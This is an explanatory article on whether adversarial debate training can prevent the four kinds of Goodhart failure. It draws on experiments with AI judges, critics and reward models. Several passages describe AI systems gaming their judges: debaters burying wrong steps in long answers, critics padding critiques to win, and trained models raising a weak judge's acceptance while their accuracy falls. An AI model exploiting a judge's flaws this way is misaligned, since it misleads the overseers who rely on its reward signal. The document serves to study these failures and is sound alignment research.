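# Which kinds of Goodhart failure adversarial debate can and cannot neutralize

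## What debate training optimizes, and the four ways a proxy can fail

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two models argue in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and the winner earns the reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced the method in *AI safety via debate*, hoping that each model would expose errors in the other's case that the judge would have missed alone.

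A developer who uses debate wants correct answers, but training raises the rate of favourable verdicts, and a judge can favour a wrong answer. This danger is known as Goodhart's law, and it can arise through several different mechanisms. An opponent who argues back might prevent some of these but not others.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Keith Hoskin reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). Most people now know a blunter version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

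Let V be the goal and U the proxy, a measurable quantity that has tended to rise and fall with V. Nobody can select directly for V, so they select for U. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) call it a Goodhart effect when optimization itself causes this relationship to collapse. Their paper builds on an earlier proposal by Garrabrant that separated four mechanisms. Basketball gives an everyday example of each, with a player's ability as V and height as U.

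Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Height helps in basketball, but so do many other things, so a scout who signs the tallest candidate will usually miss the best one, though he will still do better than by picking at random. In the simplest model, the proxy U equals the goal V plus a random error. Selecting for a high U selects for a high error as well as a high V, so the winner's V tends to be lower than its U. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most fundamental of the four effects because it affects every inexact measure.

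Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases unlike any in which people observed the link between proxy and goal. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk, but a line fitted to ordinary heights would have predicted a superb basketball player. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two forms. In one, the learned relationship was only an approximation, good enough in the familiar range. In the other, the relationship itself changes past a boundary, as when a wind gauge reads too low because the wind exceeds the gauge's design limits.

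A coach who notices that good players are tall and puts his team in high-heeled shoes commits causal Goodhart. The shoes raise the measure U (height) without improving the goal V (playing ability). This failure comes from the intervention and would not have arisen if the coach had just picked people who were already tall. An intervention can go wrong by fixing a shared cause of the goal and the measure, by changing something that lies between them, or by setting the measure directly, as when a teacher alters test scores.

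Adversarial Goodhart needs a second party with aims of its own. College players who hope for a professional contract sometimes add an inch or two to their reported height because scouts rely on it. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish agents who had different aims all along from agents to whom the regulator has offered a reward. They call the second case a cobra effect, after a story about colonial India in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect the money. On their account, an adversary works only through the other three kinds of failure, by amplifying noise, steering selection toward unusual cases or tampering with the causal structure.

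### The debate game

Irving and colleagues start from a limit on human feedback. People can often recognise a good answer they could not have produced, but some flaws are too subtle for them to notice. A second system could point out these flaws, and the first system could then point out any flaws in the second's objections.

Their game turns this regress into a contest between two agents. Both see a question, and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and one agent's gain is the other's loss. After training, the developer can use the opening answer without running the rest of the debate.

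"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge might rule differently depending on which of these statements came last. The exchange is one path through a large tree of possible arguments, and if both agents play well, that path is evidence about the whole tree.

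The case for debate training depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat whether it holds in a given setting as an empirical question. If it does, they hope that honesty is the best strategy for both agents at equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, and that ordinary training methods can find that equilibrium. The second hope matters because, as *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) notes, the theory guarantees accurate supervision only once the debaters have converged in training.

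The founding paper supported debate with one small experiment. Two agents saw an image of a handwritten digit. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one it had to name in advance, and they took turns revealing single pixels to a judge that saw nothing else. The judge classified 59.4% of images correctly from six random pixels, while the honest side won on 88.9% when the debaters chose the six pixels.

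When the judge saw random pixels, its mistakes were scattered across the digits, but the lies that succeeded in debate clustered on 8 and 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because debaters could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so the honest debater could never point to a blank spot where an 8 would have had a stroke. Debate removed most of the scattered errors, and those that remained were concentrated where the honest debater could not rebut the lie.

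When arguments are in ordinary language, exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one, as *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) notes. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on unfamiliar scientific and technical topics. By design, about half of them began with a false belief. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among weaker AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop was not statistically significant. So the claim has some support with human judges. But nobody had trained these debaters to win, so the study doesn't show what happens when debaters are trained that way.

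### What changes when the critic leaves

Recent training experiments mostly give the two sides different roles. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a proposer writes a solution to a mathematics problem and a critic critiques it. In a longer version, the proposer adds a rebuttal. A weaker AI judge reads the whole exchange and rules on whether the final answer is correct. The experimenters sample the judge eight times and give the proposer a reward of r, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic 1 − r. If six of the eight votes go to the proposer, it receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

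The single-player baseline removes the critic. The judge reads only the solution, and the proposer still receives r. The baseline's objective is to find the answer x that maximizes U(x), while debate's is to find the x that maximizes the minimum of U(x, y) over all critiques y the critic can produce. This is the answer that holds up best against the strongest critique.

Irving and colleagues make the same comparison in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replace the judge with a fast algorithm H that outputs 1 for "accept". A lone agent can establish any claim of the form "there is an x with H(q, x) = 1", where q is the question. These are the problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check. Adding a critic changes the form to "there is an x such that for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1", which covers harder problems. If the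 number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate with optimal play covers all of PSPACE, the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and any amount of time.

They call this only an analogy because it assumes perfect play. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that any inquiry into whether a human could supervise models on PSPACE problems should centre on learning. The phrase "for every y" assumes a critic that tries every possible y, but a real critic tries what its training has taught it to try.

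Researchers also compare debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an answer and nobody argues against it, though they don't all define consultancy the same way. Carro and colleagues, using a design from Michael and colleagues (2023), let the judge ask questions and had the adviser defend each of the two candidate answers in separate runs, so it argued for the false one half the time. This did not improve their human judges' accuracy, which went from 51.25% to 48.75%. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes training a consultant as a worst-case variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model to produce outputs that people rate highly.

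*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that forcing an adviser to defend answers it would not endorse can make consultancy artificially weak. In the paper's "open consultancy", the proposer writes its own solution and then argues for it. This setup isolates the critic's contribution much better, but it still differs from the single-player baseline, where the judge sees the solution without any further argument for it.

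### Judge accuracy and proposer accuracy

Much of the experimental work on debate has tested whether it helps the judge reach better verdicts. That is the wrong final measure for a training method, because the developer will keep the trained proposer and discard the debates. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate training, instead uses proposer accuracy, which is how often the model's answers are right.

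Judge accuracy and the proposer's incentive to be right can move in opposite directions. In an invented example, the proposer is right on 80% of questions. Without a critic, the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, so 82% of its verdicts are correct (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5). With a harsh critic, the judge accepts only 50% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, and its accuracy drops to 59% (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.95). Yet the gap in average reward between right and wrong answers grows from 0.40 to 0.45, which gives the proposer slightly more reason to be right.

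Arcadia Alignment's general explanation is that the judge's signal only has to be informative on average, just as an imperfect but fixed reward model can still improve a system. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment of this kind, in which the proposer's accuracy rose while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Some mistaken verdicts also do more harm than others. Elasky and colleagues observe that accepting a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

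Training against a good judge can also produce a bad proposer. A judge might rule correctly on 95% of the answers that an untrained model writes, but always accept one rare kind of wrong answer. If right answers win nine times in ten and the rare kind wins every time, training will push the model toward the rare kind. The judge's early accuracy doesn't reveal this flaw, because the untrained model rarely writes that kind of answer.

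Training therefore depends on how the judge orders answers. After the critic's best attack and the proposer's reply, right answers must win more often than any wrong answer the proposer can find. This restates the founding claim in terms of U and V. The critic's reward is 1 − r whether an answer is right or wrong, so it has a motive to lower U for every answer. That motive helps only to the extent that wrong answers are easier to attack successfully.

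### One bias, four failures

In debate training, V is the correctness of the proposer's answer, U is the judge's verdict, and the developer is the party that relies on U. Training selects among the debaters' outputs and also turns the debaters into agents with a reason to win, much as a scout who selects players by height gives them a reason to overstate it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the developer deliberately creates the conditions for a cobra effect, then adds a second agent with the opposite incentive.

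Elasky and colleagues mention verbosity bias, a preference for long answers, among the known failings of AI judges, along with preferences for answers in a certain position and for a model's own output. If a long, wrong answer wins over a judge with verbosity bias, the cause could be any of the four failures, and we can't tell which from the win alone.

Suppose first that a model's answers vary in length by chance, between 200 and 300 words, and that length is unrelated to correctness within that range. The judge gives longer answers a small bonus. A developer who draws ten answers and keeps the highest-scoring one will get an answer that is somewhat more likely to be right than average, and also somewhat longer. This is a regressional failure, because the bonus acts as noise that weakens the selection for correctness without reversing it.

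A judge's preference for longer answers is reasonable when length carries real information in the ordinary range, as when a 400-word solution shows steps that a 100-word one leaves out. But strong selection eventually finds 5,000-word answers, which the judge skims, missing errors. This failure is extremal because the preference was sound in the range where it was tested but fails far outside it.

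For the causal version, suppose that understanding a problem makes a model more likely both to answer correctly and to write at length. If a developer notices the pattern and trains the model to write longer answers, the model pads them. The padding makes the judge's verdict more favorable without improving the model's understanding. Choosing among answers that were already long would have been harmless.

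In the adversarial case, a debater has a wrong answer to defend and has learned that the judge tires, so it buries the faulty step in the middle of eleven pages. The text may look just like the skimmed 5,000-word answer from the extremal case, and it also exploits the judge's unreliability on very long answers, but here the debater uses the length to hide the error. If the developer capped answers at 500 words, the accidental failure in the extremal case would disappear, but a debater trying to win would look for another weakness.

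### Disputed borders

That last overlap is a known problem with the taxonomy. Manheim and Garrabrant say that the variants often occur together. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that "adversarial" is so broad that it groups cases which deserve separate names, such as an agent that corrupts the reported figures and an agent that follows a badly designed incentive. It also argues that the adversarial category is defined by who is acting, while at least the regressional and extremal variants are defined statistically, which makes it hard to show that the four categories are exclusive or complete.

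The remaining objection is that regressional Goodhart may not be an instance of Goodhart's law at all. If taller players are better on average at every height, then height is as good a measure at seven feet as at six. It was imperfect before anyone selected on it, and selection has not made it worse. The post suggests reserving Goodhart's name for failures beyond this irreducible error.

In a comment on the post, Manheim conceded that the adversarial category had been less clear than the others. He later came to see every multi-agent failure as fundamentally a single-agent failure mode, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

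People who try to apply the scheme run into the same difficulty. *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy* works through all four variants for a single proxy, treating agreement as a sign of good reasoning. Its author could not decide how to classify agreement that comes from having power over people, and called it adversarial, then causal, then regressional, then adversarial again. The difference between regressional and extremal failures seemed at first to be a matter of degree, but the author settled on a practical distinction in which regressional failures fall within the normal range of experience and extremal ones fall outside it.

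These difficulties are manageable if one sorts failures by cause rather than appearance. A failure is regressional if averaging out chance variation would have prevented it, and extremal if keeping to ordinary outputs would have. It is causal if the developer could have prevented it by selecting for a feature instead of manufacturing it, and adversarial if it would not have happened without someone trying to exploit the judge. Some cases will have two causes and should carry two labels.

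The complaint that "adversarial" is too broad is right in one respect. Every trained debater has a reason to win, so in a loose sense every failure in debate training is adversarial. The term is useful only where the effort to win broke the link between verdict and correctness. The objection to the name "regressional" is also fair, but noise in the verdict still harms the developer, so it is worth asking whether a critic reduces that harm.

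### What an opponent can do to a failure

Measured against the single-player baseline, adding a critic can have four results. The judge with a taste for length shows all of them.

Debate removes the failure if the critic points out that the answer is padded and its third step is wrong, the judge checks that step, and length no longer affects which answers win. It reduces the failure if this works only some of the time, perhaps because the critic misses the faulty step in the longest answers. Long wrong answers still win too often, but less often than without a critic.

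Debate can also move the failure to another player. The proposer stops padding its answers because padding no longer helps it win, but the critic starts padding its critiques. Kenton and colleagues saw the critic do this in preliminary runs without a word limit. Its critiques grew longer until it was winning on almost every prompt, and they had to limit critiques to 150 words or fewer to restore the balance. The moved failure may do less damage than the original, since the developer discards the critiques and keeps only the answers. It may also do more, if right answers start losing as often as wrong ones and the proposer has nothing to learn from.

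Finally, debate leaves the failure in place if the judge hears the objection, understands it, and still prefers the longer answer.

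## Random error in how convincing an argument seems

How convincing a judge finds an argument depends partly on things unrelated to whether it is right. A clear opening or a lucky choice of example can make one answer seem better than another of the same quality. If these influences have no consistent direction, they act as noise, and picking the most convincing answer produces regressional Goodhart. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, proposed rating a debate design by the accuracy of the most persuasive answer. A small model shows how noise lowers this accuracy and when a critic raises it.

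### The best of n answers

Suppose each answer has a true value V, normally distributed with mean 0. Correctness is usually all or nothing, but a continuous scale keeps the arithmetic simple. The judge sees only how convincing the answer seems, C = V + e, where e is a normal error with mean 0, independent of V and different for each answer. C is the proxy U. The developer draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest C.

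Because V and e are independent, C has variance var(V) + var(e). The highest of n draws is on average m(n) standard deviations above the mean, where m(n) is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, so the winner's expected score is m(n) · sqrt(var(V) + var(e)).

Only part of that score is real. V supplies the fraction var(V) / (var(V) + var(e)) of the variance in C, and with normal variables the same fraction of any answer's score is, on average, true value. Multiplying the two expressions gives:

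expected true value of the winner = m(n) · var(V) / sqrt(var(V) + var(e))

The factor m(n) grows slowly. A formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives about 1.54 for ten draws, 2.50 for 100 (the exact figure is nearer 2.51) and 3.86 for 10,000.

With 100 answers and both variances equal to 1, the winner appears to be worth 3.55 but is actually worth 1.77. A noiseless judge would have picked an answer worth 2.51. The winner is still far better than the average answer, and drawing 10,000 answers raises its true value to 2.72. The overestimate also grows to 2.72, but regressional Goodhart is milder than the other three kinds because the developer keeps getting better answers by selecting from more of them.

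Adding a critic that points out real flaws and merits might cut the noise variance from 1 to 0.25. But the critic's objections might be more or less persuasive for reasons unrelated to the truth, which would add noise. The variances in the table below are invented for illustration.

| Case, with 100 answers and var(V) = 1 | Noise variance | Winner looks worth | Winner is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
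| Noiseless judge | 0 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| No critic | 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| Critic removes noise | 0.25 | 2.80 | 2.24 |
| Critic removes noise and adds its own, of variance 1 | 1.25 | 3.76 | 1.67 |

Without the critic in the third row, the developer would have to draw about 800 answers instead of 100 to find one worth 2.24. The critic in the last row removes just as much of the judge's noise, but the developer would do better without it. In this model, a critic helps only if it adds less noise than it removes, which here means less than 0.75. A critic's overall harshness doesn't matter, because lowering every answer's score by the same amount leaves their order unchanged.

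If an error is random from answer to answer, no feature of the answers predicts it, so the proposer can't learn to exploit it. In this respect, training is better than picking the best of a batch. The noise still slows training by making good and bad answers harder to tell apart. If a model can raise its score by repeating some feature, the error isn't random in this sense.

### What repetition and rebuttal can average out

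The simplest way to reduce noise is to ask the judge more than once. Kenton and colleagues sampled their judge eight times per debate. If the judge's errors were independent between samples, averaging eight of them would cut the noise variance in the model from 1 to 0.125 and raise the winner's true value from 1.77 to 2.36. Eighty samples would raise it to 2.49, and more would bring it closer to the noise-free value of 2.51 without reaching it. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that all the samples share.

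A rebuttal deals with a different source of noise. If a critic makes a false objection to a right answer, the answer loses points by bad luck, and the proposer can win them back by showing that the objection is false. Evidence that this happens is mixed. Arcadia Alignment drew 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, had a weak judge score every pair, and calculated how often the selected solution would be correct. Adding a rebuttal made the selected solutions more accurate on programming problems and visual puzzles, but less accurate on formal proofs. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals did not measurably change the judge's verdicts on code and logic. On the model pairings where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases.

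The rules for the critic may explain the difference. Arcadia Alignment's prompt forbade the critic to concede, so it had to attack even correct answers, and those attacks needed a rebuttal. In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, the critic could agree with the proposer, which left fewer false objections for a rebuttal to correct.

The developer still selects for whatever noise remains. In the third row of the table, where the critic adds no noise, the winning answer appears to be worth 2.80 but is worth 2.24.

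### The noise a critic brings

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) suggests several reasons why discussion among AI judges can make their verdicts less robust. An agent with a dominant tone or a well-structured case can persuade the others of a false conclusion, an argument made early and often can become an anchor, and long exchanges fill up with redundant text. The paper supports these proposed explanations with selected cases.

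Training or selecting a critic to win could make this error worse. Suppose each critique changes an answer's score by a random amount with variance 1, unrelated to whether the answer is right. Averaging the scores over ten critiques reduces the variance to 0.1. If a developer instead keeps only the most damaging of the ten, every answer's score falls by about 1.54 on average. This shift doesn't affect how the answers rank, but the remaining variance is about 0.34, over three times as much as with averaging.

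Arcadia Alignment's results mostly fit this pattern. Adding a critic made the selected solutions more accurate, but choosing the most damaging of several critiques added almost nothing, and on programming problems without a rebuttal the effect of that choice was "noisy or negative". According to a follow-up comment on the post, averaging over the extra critiques had a large effect, while searching for the strongest had little effect except on programming problems with a rebuttal.

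Critiques also differ in quality. On five of the ten programming questions, optimizing the critic helped, because stronger critiques were better at finding an input on which the program failed. In one published example, the proposer guessed a formula for the average length of a random walk that must visit every point of a tree. In a weak critique, the critic tried several small cases and found no error, and the judge gave the wrong solution a 59% chance of being correct. In a stronger one, the critic pointed out that the formula gives 6 instead of 4 for a tree with two branches of length one, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

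The right answer is 5. The walker reaches one branch tip in one step, and each attempt to reach the other takes two steps and succeeds half the time, which adds four steps on average. The critique was right that the formula was wrong, but the calculation that convinced the judge was also wrong. The error did no harm here, but the same mistake in a critique of a correct formula could have led the judge to reject a right answer.

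*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that persuasive skill can be more than noise. The researchers made debaters more persuasive by several methods, including best-of-n selection, and the judge became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. When they did the same to a lone consultant, the judge became less accurate. But the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, so part of being persuasive was finding the right passage to quote. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage in such experiments weakens when the judge can read the text too.

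### When the noise has a heavy tail

The model so far assumes normally distributed noise, in which huge errors are extremely rare. Some quantities, such as financial returns, are heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If the judge's errors are heavy-tailed, strong selection can fail completely.

If an answer scores 10, and V and e are both normal with variance 1, the most likely explanation is an even split, with a true value of 5 and an error of 5. If V stays normal but the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x³, an error above 10 has one chance in 1,000, while a true value above 5 has about one chance in 3.5 million, so the answer is almost certainly an ordinary one that the judge has greatly overrated.

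Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved general versions of both results in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, for answers whose score, V plus an independent error, exceeds some threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average V of those answers falls back to the average for all answers as the threshold rises, so the developer ends up no better off than without selection. If the error has a light enough tail and V has no upper limit, the average V instead rises without bound.

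They also showed that a common safeguard, penalizing a model in training for moving too far from its original behaviour, doesn't solve the problem. A model can produce outputs with a very large error t with a small probability c/t, where c is a constant. This adds about c to its average reward, and the penalty shrinks toward zero as t grows. The average reward can therefore rise by any amount while the model barely changes and its answers get no better.

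When errors follow the 1/x³ rule, averaging makes huge errors rarer, but hard enough selection will still find them. The average of eight independent samples exceeds a large x mainly when one sample exceeds about 8x, and the chance of that is roughly 8/(8x)³, or 1/(64x³). That is 64 times smaller than the chance for a single sample, but it still falls in proportion to 1/x³.

A critic could cut off the upper tail of the judge's errors, which averaging can't do, if it exposes the answers the judge has most overrated and the judge listens. Hugely overrating a critique also does less damage to this kind of selection than hugely overrating an answer, because it eliminates one candidate out of 100 instead of deciding which one wins.

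Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too, but these were small reward models, not debate judges. In debate training, a verdict is usually a probability or a share of votes, so it can't exceed 1, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. The bound doesn't correct the ranking, however, since an answer that wins all eight votes by chance still beats a better one that wins seven.

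Light tails are not enough if the size of the error depends on V. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the judge is noisy about mediocre answers, those with V between −1 and 1, and exact about the rest. Its errors average zero at every level of quality. But a score of 5 is thousands of times more likely to come from an overrated mediocre answer than from one really worth 5, so strong selection returns mediocre answers. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a similar dependence explains why other researchers have seen true quality fall under strong selection even though reward models appear light-tailed. To fix this, a critic would have to reduce the noise most where the judge is least reliable, rather than evenly.

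### Whose errors end up in the verdict

Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic makes a weak judge's verdicts more accurate. A strong model proposed a solution, and a second copy of that model, the critic, decided whether to agree and argued for its position. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this setup with open consultancy, which has no critic, on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers a program can check.

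The verdicts were scored by macro-F1, the average of one F1 score for right answers and another for wrong answers. Each F1 score combines precision (how often the judge is correct when it gives that label) and recall (how many of the answers that should get that label receive it). If 60.8% of solutions are right, a judge that approves everything is 60.8% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only 37.8 out of 100.

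Debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points on three of the five pairings of debater and judge and showed no effect on the other two. The 7-point figure comes from rerunning one pairing with a simpler prompt, which reduced its gain from 14.0 points to 7.3. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a follow-up post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), added three pairings on mathematics and reported gains on five of the eight in total. It also scored a judge that sees only the solution, which is closer to the single-player baseline than consultancy is.

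| Task | Debater and judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 73.9 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 69.0 |
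| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 74.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 57.5 |

In mathematics, the measured benefit of debate depends heavily on the baseline. Debate looks good compared with consultancy, where the proposer's defence of its own solution made every judge worse. Compared with a judge that only reads the solution, the larger Qwen pairing gains about 5 points instead of 15, the gpt-oss pairing gains nothing, and the smallest pairing loses 5 points. The three large gains in logic and code appear against both baselines.

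Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference between pairings to two conditions. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it reads the solution alone. The judge must also check what the critic says rather than just summarize it. Of the original five pairings, the three that gained met both conditions and the other two met neither, so these results can't show which condition matters more. With the gpt-oss models, for instance, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts reviewed without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

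The first condition is close to the rule in the noise model, and the judges' behaviour suggests why. Where debate helped, the judge's macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's own. The judge had largely adopted the critic's opinions, including its errors. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of that drop probably reflects harder questions, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was often rubber-stamping the critic's opinion. A judge that does this replaces its own noise with the critic's, which helps only when the critic's noise is smaller.

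In the three original pairings that improved, most of the gain came from catching wrong solutions, which is more useful for training than rejecting fewer right ones. The judge accepted 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about the same share of right ones.

A commenter on the post objected that macro-F1 favours judges who divide their verdicts more evenly, and might therefore overstate debate's benefit. Elasky and colleagues replied with other measures. Plain accuracy also rose by 7.6 to 10.9 points in the three pairings with large gains, so the metric didn't create the effect. The commenter's other objection, that a critic allowed to agree with the proposer is more like an assistant to the judge than an opponent, is harder to answer. Such a critic has no incentive to make a false objection sound good, so it adds little of the noise that made the critic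 fail in the last row of the first table. These experiments show that an independent second opinion can reduce a judge's errors, but not that a critic trained to win would do so.

### Debate or just more checking

A side study in *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper about generating fresh test problems for AI models, found an even larger improvement. It used 195 candidate answers, 58 right and 137 wrong, to 58 hard competition problems in mathematics. In one condition, a single GPT-5.2 judge accepted or rejected each answer. In the other, five copies of GPT-5.2 discussed each answer for up to five rounds. Each copy had its own job, such as checking the algebra, testing boundary cases or solving the problem independently, and the group accepted an answer only if at least three copies found positive support for it.

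| Average over three runs | Single judge | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted (of 137) | 24.7 | 3.0 |
| Right answers rejected (of 58) | 27.7 | 21.0 |
| Share of accepted answers that were right | 55.1% | 92.5% |

A stricter standard for acceptance would reduce the number of wrong answers accepted but increase the number of right answers rejected. Both fell, so the group was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is a big change for anyone selecting among answers, because nearly half of the answers the single judge accepted were wrong.

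But the group used up to 25 model calls per answer and the single judge used one, so Cheng and colleagues credit the gain to the whole system, including the larger number of calls. Some of the gain could come from averaging over independent errors, which needs no debate. Some could come from dividing the work, since a judge told to test boundary cases may notice things that a judge with general instructions misses. The study did not test 25 separate verdicts from the single judge, which would have isolated the first effect, or five specialists who never read each other's arguments, which would have isolated the second. It also had no proposer defending an answer and no critic rewarded for defeating it, so it is better evidence that careful checking helps than that an opponent does.

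Elasky and colleagues partly controlled for computing effort. On the programming problems, they gave the judge a second independent consultant, which doubled the computation used for consultancy but did not close the gap with debate. The second consultant added more advocacy but didn't check the first one's answer. At least on those problems, extra text did not help the judge as much as a critic that had examined the solution.

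## Answers outside the range where the judge is reliable

Before using a judge to reward a model, a developer will normally test it on answers from a model that wasn't optimized for the judge's score. Training then pushes the model toward whatever scores highest, and it may start to write answers unlike any in the test. If the judge's verdicts no longer reliably match correctness on those answers, the failure is extremal. Selecting harder for high scores can then make answers worse, whereas with normally distributed noise it still finds better answers, though not as good as their scores suggest.

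### Selecting past the edge

Garrabrant's illustration of this failure involves only sampling, with no training or opponent. The proxy U and the goal V are correlated normal variables, restricted to points inside a large circle around the origin. The circle represents a limit on what is possible. The procedure draws a number of points and selects the one with the highest U. At first, drawing more points raises both U and V for the selected point. With enough draws, however, the selected point lies at the edge of the circle where U is at its maximum and V is zero.

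The table works this out for a correlation of 0.8, variances of 1 before the cut, and a circle of radius 4.

| U of the selected point | Draws needed to get one this high, roughly | Average V of points with this U |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 15 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 200 | 1.96 |
| 2.9 | 1,200 | 2.08 |
| 3.5 | 200,000 | 1.67 |
| 3.9 | over 2 billion | 0.75 |
| 4.0 | out of reach | 0 |

Up to about 1,200 draws, selecting on U works well. After that, every gain in U lowers V. The circle removes only about three points in a thousand, so someone who checked the proxy on a few dozen draws would see a strong relationship and no sign of an edge.

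Sampling needs billions of draws to do serious damage here. Training can do the same damage sooner because it changes which answers the model tends to write, so it doesn't depend on drawing a rare one.

### Over-optimization curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the same rise and fall in language models. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. It compared pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on its preferences. They then optimized against a small model and scored the results with the large one. The large model's score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

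They measured optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence, which expresses how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the original one. For best-of-n selection, this formula fitted the large model's score:

true score = d(α − βd)

Here α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly that gain shrinks. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the curve for up to 60,000. Larger proxy reward models were less prone to overoptimization. The size of the model being optimized had little effect on where the peak fell.

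Gao and colleagues also pointed out that with independent, normally distributed noise, the true score would always rise with the proxy, so such noise can't produce a falling curve. The fall must have come from a different kind of noise or another type of Goodhart failure.

Those experiments used GPT-3 models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, took up a question they had left open, which is how far a developer can optimize with a given amount of preference data. In their model, the improvement in true reward can't exceed

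σ · sqrt(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons in the data, p the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ the spread of true quality. Once K passes the logarithm of the data, more optimization has nothing left to gain and risks exploiting the proxy. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied up to 300,000 comparisons for their experiments, and the predicted shape fitted the results closely.

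The ceiling rises very slowly with the number of comparisons, which appears in a logarithm under a square root. If every answer is relevant (p = 1), going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 38%. Developers can widen the range in which a learned judge is reliable by collecting more labels, but the gains are slow enough that they have good reason to look for another method.

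### The judge, or the distance between judge and model

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested whether a judge fails because the model it judges has become too clever for it, or whether there is a simpler explanation, that the judge's own quality determines how fast and how far things go wrong. He trained two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. A frozen judge provided the reward after seeing the problem and the solution but no reference answer, and there was no critic. The study covered 12 combinations of model and judge, and seven of the eight judges were at least as large as the models they judged.

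Training with the weaker judges raised acceptance without improving accuracy. When the smaller model was trained with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, the share of new answers the judge accepted rose from 68% to nearly 100% in 150 steps, while the share of new answers that were correct fell from 33% to 9%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%.

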